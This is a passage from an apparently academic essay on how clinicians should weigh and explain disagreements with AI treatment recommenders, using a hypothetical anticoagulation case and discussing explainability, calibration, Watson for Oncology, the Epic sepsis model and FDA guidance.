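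Agreement with the radiologist also varied with participants' attitudes to medicine. About 40% were "maximizers", who generally want doctors to do everything possible. Compared with people in the middle, they agreed more with a radiologist who recommended more imaging than the AI and less with one who recommended less. Another 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to avoid unneeded treatment. They objected to the radiologist who recommended more imaging but didn't significantly favour the one who recommended less.

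Madanay and colleagues suggest that minimizers may have trusted the AI too readily, or that the mention of a higher cancer risk may have frightened them. But their reaction need not have been a mistake. Participants didn't know how accurate the AI or the radiologist was, and learning that a second reader has found a higher risk is a reason to want another test. The participants were also members of the public imagining a scan, and patients choosing between treatments might react differently.

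In the British project, a patient panel reviewed six consultations involving an AI system. The panel thought worse of clinicians who disagreed with the system, and said such disagreement would leave patients anxious and unsure whom to trust. Members also wondered why a clinician would use a system and then not follow its advice. They expected the clinician to be blamed if a patient came to harm, especially for having rejected the recommendation. These reactions are easy to understand, though a panel discussion can't show how common they are.

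Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, found something similar when 135 American adults had a stress-management session with a simulated doctor, who then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. Disagreement made the medical advice seem more uncertain, which reduced trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible but the doctor seem lazier. (Penn State's news release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links laziness to disagreement instead.) The evidence is limited because the "doctor" was also a language model.

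### Telling patients about an overridden recommendation

These reactions are the main argument against telling patients that a clinician has overridden a system. A patient who loses confidence in a good plan may not follow it. Madanay and colleagues point out that clinicians who expect such reactions may also order unnecessary tests or go along with the AI. Offering two recommendations can also burden patients with choosing between two sources of expertise. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion, with guidance on using that discretion, and note that clinicians already use many tools without mentioning them.

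The main argument for telling patients is that they can't choose a treatment they haven't heard of. If both plans are reasonable, presenting only the clinician's could be paternalistic in the way McDougall feared Watson could be, but with the clinician's values hidden instead of the system's. Patients also expect to know when AI is involved, according to research cited in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak et al., 2026). A patient might later find the system's output in their medical record, which could damage trust more than an explanation at the time.

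Clinicians can reconcile the arguments more easily if they treat the rejected option and the system that recommended it as separate matters. Dr Parker should tell her patient that full-dose anticoagulation is a reasonable alternative, as she should if PE-TER did not exist. Whether she should mention PE-TER depends on whether its recommendation is useful evidence. PE-TER has a good record, so the patient may reasonably want to know that it recommended treatment. If it had done so only because someone had entered the wrong age, telling the patient would worry her without helping her choose.

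How the clinician explains the disagreement also matters. Di Nucci and colleagues argue that "It's what Watson recommends" doesn't give a patient enough information to consent, and that "It's what I recommend" is little better, though the patient can at least question the doctor. "I disagree with the computer" has the same weakness. Dr Parker should explain what each plan is meant to prevent and what it risks.

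Cheng Chen, the experiment's first author, suggests a gentler approach: the doctor says that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring together. This might reassure patients, but they could fail to realise that the tool had recommended a different treatment. Chen's co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggests explaining why the doctor and the tool disagree, for example because the tool's data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is not Western. That is more informative, provided the doctor has good reason to think the explanation is correct.

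It may also help to tell patients that the doctor reached a view first. In two German experiments with 489 and 570 people, Schaffernak and colleagues found that participants trusted medical decisions less when an AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of an image. In the second experiment, this difference disappeared if the doctor had examined the images before seeing the AI's output. Neither experiment involved a disagreement, so it isn't clear whether this would reassure a patient whose doctor has rejected the AI's advice.

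## What a clinician must know to judge a recommendation

Dr Parker can't explain to her patient why PE-TER disagrees with her unless she knows something about the recommendation. She might want to know which of the patient's data the system used, why it chose this treatment, what published evidence supports the treatment, and how often the system has been right for similar patients. Clinicians need answers like these to verify a decision and correct its errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (2020).

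The main dispute is over whether a clinician needs to know the system's reasons. Some philosophers think a clinician can do without them if the system's track record is good enough. Others think a good track record is little help to a clinician who disagrees with the system about a particular patient.

### What each kind of information can reveal

Suppose PE-TER is wrong to recommend a full dose of anticoagulant. Whether Dr Parker notices depends on what went wrong and what she can see.

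| What Dr Parker learns | An error this can expose | An error this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which data PE-TER used | It had no record of the earlier bleed | It had the record but gave it too little weight |
| Why it chose the full dose | It treated the earlier bleed as a sign of safety | The scan report it relied on was wrong |
| What published evidence supports the full dose | The trials left out patients who had bled before | It used an out-of-date kidney test |
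| How often it has been right for similar patients | It does badly for patients who have bled before | It made an unusual mistake tonight |

A list of the data is the easiest to check, because Dr Parker can compare it with the patient in front of her. Some anticoagulants build up in the body when the kidneys work poorly, so it matters if PE-TER's latest kidney result is six months old. The list also shows what the system can't have considered, since, as Funer and Wiesing point out, it can't use anything that nobody measured or recorded. But a list of one patient's data doesn't show anything about the system's training. Clinicians in some countries stopped using Watson for Oncology because it reflected American cancer care, which they could not have learned from a patient's file.

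Knowing the reasons for a recommendation can help a clinician spot a different kind of mistake. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The predictions were accurate for patients who got that care, but using them to decide who needed it would have been dangerous. A doctor who saw only a low risk score might have sent an asthmatic patient home, but would have known something was wrong on seeing that asthma had lowered the score.

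PE-TER could go wrong in the same way. If doctors had given full doses to patients with past bleeds only when those bleeds were minor, the records would show people with past bleeds doing well on full doses. An explanation that listed the bleed as a reason for the full dose would alert Dr Parker to the problem.

Published evidence lets her judge the treatment separately from the software. She could check whether the trials included clots as small as this one, or patients with kidney disease. But the evidence on small clots is mixed, so if PE-TER cites a sound study for a full dose, she could cite another for monitoring. Even with good evidence, an individual patient may be an outlier. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) calls this an "epistemic gap" between statistics and the individual.

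### What counts as a good track record

Physicians often ask about a system's record first. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), they wanted to know its error rates, its false positives and whether anyone had validated it properly. They also worried, as one radiologist put it, that "the software will never say that it doesn't know", even where a doctor would remain uncertain.

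A program can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the cases it is meant to find. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (2026) discusses software that looks for blood clots in people with cancer. Few of their routine scans show an unexpected clot in the lung. If 3 in 100 do, a program that never reports one is right 97% of the time. Software trained at specialist cancer centres may also do worse in a community hospital.

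It would help if the system stated how confident it was and its confidence was calibrated, meaning that recommendations it gives with 90% confidence turn out right about 90% of the time. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) recommends that health systems ask for evidence of this. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the recommendations into groups by stated confidence and calculate

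sum over groups of (group's share of all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated system scores 0, but a system that is overconfident about patients like Dr Parker's can also score 0. Suppose PE-TER gives 1,000 recommendations, all with 90% confidence. It is right for 828 of the 900 patients who have never bled (92%) and for 72 of the 100 who have (72%). Overall, it is right for 900 of the 1,000, so its calibration error is 0. Dr Parker would still be wrong to think that PE-TER has a 90% chance of being right about her patient, who has bled before.

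She therefore needs PE-TER's record for similar patients, but the more closely they resemble hers, the fewer there will be. If PE-TER was right for 170 of 200 patients with a past bleed, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 90%. If it was right for 17 of the 20 who also had kidney disease and a small clot, the interval runs from about 62% to 97%. These figures assume that somebody can tell which recommendations were right, which is often hard for treatments.

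### Whether a good record can replace reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors needn't reject an AI system for being opaque, and that developers should concentrate on testing whether it is accurate for a specific task. He has pointed out that doctors prescribe lithium without knowing why it works. As Funer summarises the argument, doctors know too little about the causes of disease to insist on explanations, and they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors' own judgements can also be opaque, and theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong. Surgeons, for example, long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed otherwise.

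Funer objects that a doctor's judgement isn't opaque in the same way, because a patient can question the doctor and decide whether the answers make sense. This is a real difference, although people also invent reasons for decisions they made on instinct.

A better reply to the comparison with lithium is that a doctor who prescribes it knows why it suits the patient, even without knowing how it works. The patient has unstable moods, and the doctor can look up trials in people with the same condition and check their ages, their doses and how many improved. A doctor who follows an opaque recommendation may not know which facts about the patient led to it.

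That reply is strongest when a system recommends something unexpected, such as a drug that researchers have tested only for another illness. It is weaker for PE-TER. Dr Parker knows what heparin does and can read the trials herself, so she can assess the full dose without knowing how PE-TER arrived at it. But she can't tell whether PE-TER based its recommendation on something about this patient that she missed.

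A trial of PE-TER itself would make the evidence for it more comparable to the evidence for lithium, but perhaps only temporarily. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A trial of last year's version may therefore provide little evidence about this year's.

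### The cost of demanding reasons

London's argument matters most if explainable systems are less accurate. Some writers have called preferring them anyway a "lethal prejudice", because the extra errors could kill patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a system helps patients only if doctors interpret its output well, so the lethal prejudice could instead be a preference for accurate but opaque systems.

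Either side could be right, depending on how many errors an AI's reasons help doctors catch. Suppose an opaque system is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and an explainable one for 860. Doctors wrongly reject 2% of each system's correct recommendations. Without reasons, they catch 10% of the wrong ones and choose the right treatment instead.

| System | Share of errors caught | Patients who get the right treatment |
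|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 10% | 892 |
| Explainable | 20% | 871 |
| Explainable | 40% | 899 |

In this example, the explainable system is better only if its explanations raise the share of errors caught from 10% to more than about 35%. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations can have an effect anywhere near that large.

### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a fuller account of why a clinician might trust an opaque system. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Put as a comparison of probabilities, the claim is that

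P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier success was luck)

Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculation. To show that a system is reliable, Durán and Jongsma rely on four indicators, all of which Dr Parker could ask about:

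- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model. PE-TER's advice shouldn't change much if they train it on a different half of the same records.
- **History of use.** PE-TER has been in routine care for more than five years, and its failures count as much as its successes.
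- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists evaluate the system and its results. A system may be more reliable in one hospital than in another, so local specialists' views matter.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that software for explaining an opaque system solves the problem. Suppose a second program reports that clot size mattered most to PE-TER. Dr Parker can't see how that program works either, so she has swapped one opaque system for another. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to this kind of criticism. It accepts that such explanations only approximate what the system did, but argues that they can still help clinicians understand its behaviour, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. Dr Parker could also test the explanation by changing the clot size given to PE-TER. If the recommendation never changes, the second program is probably wrong.

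Durán and Jongsma conclude that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its result but not, by itself, acting on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Doctors who saw a raised risk could trust the prediction completely and still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, to be safe, while others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects.

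The distinction is harder to apply to a treatment recommender, because its output is already advice. Véliz and colleagues, like McDougall, worry that such advice may contain hidden value judgements. Dr Parker would need to trust both PE-TER's forecasts of clots and bleeds and the way its developers weighed the two risks against each other.

### When the record doesn't settle the case

Véliz and colleagues also warn that a system can stop being reliable without anyone noticing. They imagine an algorithm that has learned that patients in one postal district, near a toxic factory, tend to have aggressive cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm doesn't adjust, so it overestimates how serious these patients' cancers are. Some patients have a tumour removed that would never have harmed them, and because they do well afterwards, the operations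 look like successes. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. If PE-TER recommended anticoagulants for clots that would have dissolved on their own, its record might look excellent for the same reason.

Funer considers Dr Parker's case the hardest, because an opaque system contradicts her and she still disagrees after checking her reasoning. She has no way to compare her reasons with the system's record, which Funer calls a stalemate. Passing the choice to the patient wouldn't resolve it, because the patient can't compare them either. Funer proposes that the more serious a decision is, the more insight a clinician should have into how the system reached its recommendation.

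That proposal has a drawback, because a less accurate system does the most harm in serious decisions. The stalemate also isn't complete, because PE-TER's record can give Dr Parker a reason to trust its recommendation. But the record she usually has is an average that includes thousands of easy cases in which every doctor would have agreed with PE-TER. She needs to know how often PE-TER was right when it recommended a full dose and an experienced clinician wanted to monitor. A hospital that recorded such disagreements could estimate this, though from few cases with uncertain outcomes.

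Clinicians also worry about having to defend their decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) describes the complaint that a doctor may be liable for following bad advice from an opaque system, but has no reasoning to refute when rejecting it. The review supports those who doubt that explanations are necessary. A doctor can use everything else known about the patient to justify rejecting a recommendation. Dr Parker can say why she favours monitoring without saying where PE-TER went wrong, though her case would be stronger if she could do both.

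### Whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice

Researchers have tested explanations by giving clinicians the same kind of AI advice with and without an explanation. They have often measured trust, which explanations can raise, lower or leave unchanged, as *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) notes. But more trust is an improvement only if the advice deserves it, so experiments that measure clinicians' decisions are more useful.

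*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first papers to study treatment. The researchers asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose significantly worse than they did unaided. The explanation did not prevent the harm, but this comparison does not show whether it added to it.

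*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI advice affects the doses that intensive care doctors choose. Some of the researchers had helped to build the AI Clinician. In the study, 86 doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 cases. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple display of which patient data mattered most. The AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them.

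In 2024 the group followed this with *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, in which nineteen intensive care physicians prescribed for a simulated patient before and after seeing an AI recommendation with four types of explanation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something odd. But they didn't look any longer at the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe, though one would expect a puzzled doctor to do so. The sample was small, and the time physicians spend looking at an explanation doesn't show whether they used it.

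The largest of these experiments concerned diagnosis. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy changed as follows:

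| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss from the biased models. The confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, so explanations may help a little, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the earlier hypothetical example, doctors had to catch an extra 25 in every 100 errors to justify the less accurate system, and even a 7.2-point gain is well short of that.

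Other results suggest that a specific explanation can be persuasive whether or not the advice is right. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area highlighted, while others saw similar images from past patients. Physicians who saw highlighting were right more often than those who saw past images when the advice was correct (92.8% versus 85.3%), but not when it was wrong (23.6% versus 26.1%).

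Clinicians sometimes accept only part of a recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians an AI system that explained its treatment recommendations for sepsis. The explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the system, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. Experiments that score answers only as right or wrong don't capture this behaviour, which resembles the compromises open to Dr Parker.

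### Reasons and citations from language models

Unlike a heatmap, a language model can give reasons in fluent medical prose, but fluency isn't evidence that its recommendation is right. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, separates producing a good reply from choosing a good treatment. A model can learn to write good replies by imitating what people write, but it can't learn to choose good treatments by imitation alone, because what clinicians usually recommend may not be what helps patients most. Its rationale for a full dose might read exactly like a specialist's without showing that the dose is better than monitoring.

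A model's reasons can still be useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2025), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases from radiologists. Some radiologists had no help, while others saw a model's diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or the diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with the step-by-step reasoning was 12.2% higher than with no help and 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also more accurate than those who saw the comparison.

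Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. But average accuracy can also rise because reasons make all advice more persuasive. Imagine 100 cases in which a model is right 80 times, and doctors who reject its advice always choose the opposite of two options:

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
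| Persuasive reasons | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |

The doctors do better overall when they see the reasons, even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. If the mistakes they miss are dangerous, patients could be worse off.

Reading a model's reasoning is also an imprecise way to judge the model. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine cases by language models and doctors. The analyses included the principles of treatment. The physicians generally rated a model higher if it did better on medical benchmarks, but their ratings rose less as benchmark scores got higher. This might mean that benchmarks exaggerate the differences between the best models, or that physicians can't see differences that matter. Either way, a doctor who finds an answer impressive has learned less about its reliability than they might think.

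Citations should be easier to check. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources didn't fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates may have fallen. But citations can make an answer look checked when nobody has checked it, and they protect patients only if the clinician opens them.

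The experiments provide little evidence that explanations reliably help clinicians reject bad advice, and some evidence that they make advice more persuasive. Some of the experiments tested diagnosis, not treatment, and several used heatmaps or lists of important factors, which are hard to check. Dr Parker can't compare "Clot size: high importance" with anything she knows about her patient, but she would know at once that "No previous bleeding recorded" was wrong.

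## What clinicians can in fact find out

Dr Parker has perhaps ten minutes to check PE-TER's recommendation before another patient needs her. In that time she can learn something about the treatment, because researchers have published studies of small clots. She can learn much less about PE-TER, because its developer holds most of the information about it.

### Ten minutes with the literature

Clinicians spend less than ten minutes on most clinical questions. Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman (2014), in *Clinical Questions Raised by Clinicians at the Point of Care*, combined studies of how clinicians look things up. Clinicians had about one question for every two patients. They looked for an answer to 51% of their questions and found one for 78% of those, so they answered about 40% overall. The main obstacles were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed.

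Searching is quicker than it was at the time of many of those studies, but consultations are still short. *International variations in primary care physician consultation time* (Irving and colleagues, 2017) reports average consultation lengths ranging from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden. In 18 countries that together have about half the world's population, the average was five minutes or less.

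A quick search can still be worthwhile. Dr Parker might find *Risk for Recurrent Venous Thromboembolism in Patients With Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism Managed Without Anticoagulation*, a 2022 study by Le Gal and colleagues. Of 266 patients with small clots who went without anticoagulants, eight (3.1%) had another clot within 90 days, none of them fatal. The rate was 2.1% for patients with a single small clot and 5.7% for those with several.

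The researchers withheld treatment only after an ultrasound had found no clots in the patient's legs, and they repeated the scan a week later. If nobody has scanned her patient's legs, Dr Parker can't take the low rate as support for monitoring. She has learned in a few minutes that she should order an ultrasound.

The study's abstract is free and mentions the ultrasound, but she needs the full article to find out how many of the patients had kidney disease or had bled before. Piwowar and colleagues estimated in *The state of OA* (2018) that about 45% of research articles published in 2015 were free to read. Access has since improved. For example, papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health and accepted since July 2025 must be free as soon as they are published. But clinicians still rely on older trials, which may remain behind paywalls.

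A doctor's access to those articles depends largely on their employer. University hospitals usually have a library with many subscriptions, while a small private practice may have none. In poorer countries, the World Health Organization's Hinari programme offers free or cheap access to thousands of journals. It registers institutions, however, so a doctor working alone may not be able to use it.

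Clinicians who can't open an article may rely on its abstract, which can mislead them. Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested this by giving 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main measure. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read the original abstracts, which emphasised favourable results, rated the treatments' benefit at 3.6 on average, compared with 2.9 among those who read versions rewritten without that emphasis. The difference is modest, but these clinicians had all published trials themselves, so one would expect them to be hard to mislead.

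The full article helps only if the clinician can interpret it. Windish, Huot and Green (2007) tested 277 American doctors training in internal medicine on the statistics used in medical journals. The trainees answered 41% of the questions correctly on average, and three quarters said they didn't understand all the statistics they came across. Doctors with research training scored 72%. A resident checking PE-TER at night might find the right study and still misread it.

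### Tools that do the reading

Point-of-care reference tools deal with some of these obstacles by summarising the research in advance. UpToDate, one of the best known, has physicians write and update articles on common clinical questions, so readers don't need to find or appraise each trial. But it requires a paid subscription, and an article about small clots in general may not cover a patient who also has kidney disease and a past bleed.

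OpenEvidence writes an answer to the specific question a clinician asks, and verified American clinicians can use it free because advertisers pay for it. In 2025 it announced agreements with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and of JAMA and its sister journals. These have reduced the paywall problem by letting it draw on the journals' full articles and not only the abstracts.

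A licence for the software to use an article doesn't necessarily let the clinician open it to check the summary. These agreements also cover only some publishers. If the best study of a question is in a journal they don't cover, the answer may rely on its abstract or on a weaker study that the software can read in full. A clinician can't easily tell from a list of famous journals what is missing.

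### Whether the sources support the answer

The first problem with chatbots' medical references was that many didn't exist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write 30 short medical papers and checked the 115 references it produced. Of these, 47% were made up, 46% were real but contained errors, and only 7% were real and accurate.

Tools that search before they answer now usually link to real pages, but those pages don't always support what the tools say. Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search weren't supported by the pages it cited. That figure is approximate because they used software to check each statement, and its results matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. The study didn't include OpenEvidence, so it doesn't show how often that platform's citations fail.

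An unsupported statement with a real link is harder to notice than an invented reference, because the clinician has to open the source and read it. Suppose an answer contains ten statements and the sources don't support three of them. If Dr Parker checks two statements at random, the chance that both are supported is

7/10 × 6/9 ≈ 47%

so she has about a 53% chance of finding a problem. Checking three raises this to 71%. She would do better to choose the statement that matters most to the decision. If an answer says that patients like hers do well without anticoagulants, that is the one to check.

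A statement can be misleading even when its source supports it. An assistant might write that about 3% of untreated patients with small clots had another clot within 90 days, and cite Le Gal and colleagues. The citation would be accurate and would count as a success in a study like Wu and colleagues'. But Dr Parker could make a bad decision if the answer left out the ultrasound.

### Watson for Oncology

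Watson for Oncology shows how little a list of references can reveal about why a system recommends a treatment. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and IBM advertised this. The system had access to more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks. As Di Nucci and colleagues recount, each treatment came with two sets of links, one to papers that the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had chosen to support it and one to papers that Watson had found.

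In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the news outlet STAT reported that Watson's recommendations came mainly from its training by the New York doctors, though a user might reasonably have thought that it ranked treatments by analysing all this literature. A clinician could learn from the papers that a treatment was reasonable, but not why Watson ranked it above the next one on the list, because the ranking often reflected what a few specialists at one wealthy American hospital would have done.

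IBM promoted Watson with concordance studies, which measured how often it agreed with local cancer doctors. At an Indian hospital, it agreed with them in 96.4% of lung, 92.7% of rectal and 81.0% of colon cancer cases. A study in Thailand found 83% agreement overall, with lower rates for breast cancer (76%) and stomach cancer (78%). The Thai researchers attributed some of the disagreement to local doctors' preference for guidelines from outside the United States.

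These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that the studies counted Watson as agreeing if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere among the treatments it recommended or listed as worth considering. IBM funded the Indian study and employed some of the Thai study's authors. Agreement was also much lower elsewhere. STAT reported that a Danish hospital dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases.

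Even honestly reported concordance figures are of little use to a clinician who disagrees with the system. If Watson and the doctors agree in 96% of cases, the figure doesn't show who was right in the other 4%.

In July 2018 Ross and Swetlitz described internal IBM documents from the previous summer. The documents said that cancer specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the documents, this was partly because doctors had trained Watson on a small number of made-up patients instead of real patients' records, with as few as 106 cases for ovarian cancer and 635 for lung cancer. For some cancers, only one or two specialists had provided the recommendations used in training.

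In one example, Watson suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warned against giving it to patients like him. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a hypothetical case used to test the system, and the report did not show that the advice had harmed any patient.

Most oncologists would have caught that mistake because they know the drug. They would have had much more trouble noticing that Watson had ranked two acceptable treatments in the wrong order, or that it had been trained on imaginary patients. The documents suggest that IBM knew about the problems roughly a year before the public did. American regulators weren't checking Watson because, as Luxton explains, they regarded it as a tool under physicians' control rather than a medical device. IBM later stopped selling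 Watson, and in 2022 it sold much of its health business.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model is a clearer case of a developer's figures not matching its model's performance in a hospital. The model calculated hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 but had published little about how the model worked or how the company had tested it.

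Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Its AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, their results correspond to these numbers of hospital stays:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
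|---|---|---|
| **Score reached the threshold** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **Score stayed below it** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what staff already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

The 12% figure would have helped a nurse or doctor who disagreed with an alert, because it would have shown that most alerts were wrong. They couldn't have learned this from Epic's AUC, even if it had been accurate. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is and where the hospital sets the threshold.

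Epic objected that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to their hospital, as customers were supposed to. That may explain some of the false alarms, although changing the threshold can't improve the AUC. In 2022 STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more standard definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it.

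Later research at Michigan suggested one reason the original model had looked better than it was. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that it seemed accurate when they included its scores from a patient's whole stay, but its accuracy fell close to chance when they included only scores from before staff had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

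No clinician could have discovered this during a shift. Researchers with access to tens of thousands of records discovered it several years after hospitals had begun using the model. Many other products have little independent evidence behind them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) looked for studies of 100 AI products on sale to European radiologists and found no peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for 64 of them.

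### The FDA's test of independent review

American law encourages some developers to let clinicians check a recommendation, but it doesn't require all of them to. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Its developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and so not rely mainly on them.

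The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it interprets these criteria in final guidance issued in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the fourth by stating which patients the software is for and what data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the kinds of patients in the data and the results of any clinical studies. With each recommendation, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The most important information should come first, so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed.

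The warning about missing data would probably help Dr Parker most.

The FDA's examples show how demanding the test can be. One imaginary program, which ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, fails because it doesn't give clinicians the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Another suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer says it trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the software fails because clinicians can't see which of the patient's data it used or which factors mattered most. Watson's links to papers might not have been enough for it to pass.

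But a developer whose software fails the test can still sell it as a medical device under FDA oversight. The guidance is non-binding, so developers can find other ways to meet the criterion. The criterion depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. The FDA may ask for evidence from usability testing if it has doubts, but nobody has to show that clinicians in busy hospitals actually review the information.

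Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. The agency therefore treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. An official said in a public briefing that March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software giving advice about harm that might occur within 24 hours doesn't always fail the criterion.

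PE-TER would almost certainly be a device, because a pulmonary embolism needs prompt treatment and PE-TER gives a single recommendation where guidelines allow more than one. (The FDA is willing to overlook a single recommendation only if no other option is clinically appropriate.) PE-TER's developer would therefore have to satisfy the FDA, but wouldn't have to give Dr Parker the information listed under the fourth criterion.

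This division of labour is sensible up to a point, because the agency's reviewers have time to examine data and she doesn't. But their review can't tell her whether PE-TER's input included the bleed, and the FDA may publish little about a device. Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had allowed on the market. For 126, the developers had reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected in the past. For 93, the summary didn't report testing at more than one site.

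Software built on a language model can also meet the fourth criterion. At the March briefing the same official said that such software may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its advice. The FDA has not said how accurate the software's citations would have to be. An assistant that shows its sources might appear to meet the criterion even if those sources didn't fully support a third of its statements. But a clinician who relied on those sources wouldn't really have reviewed the basis for the advice.

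### Labels in electronic records

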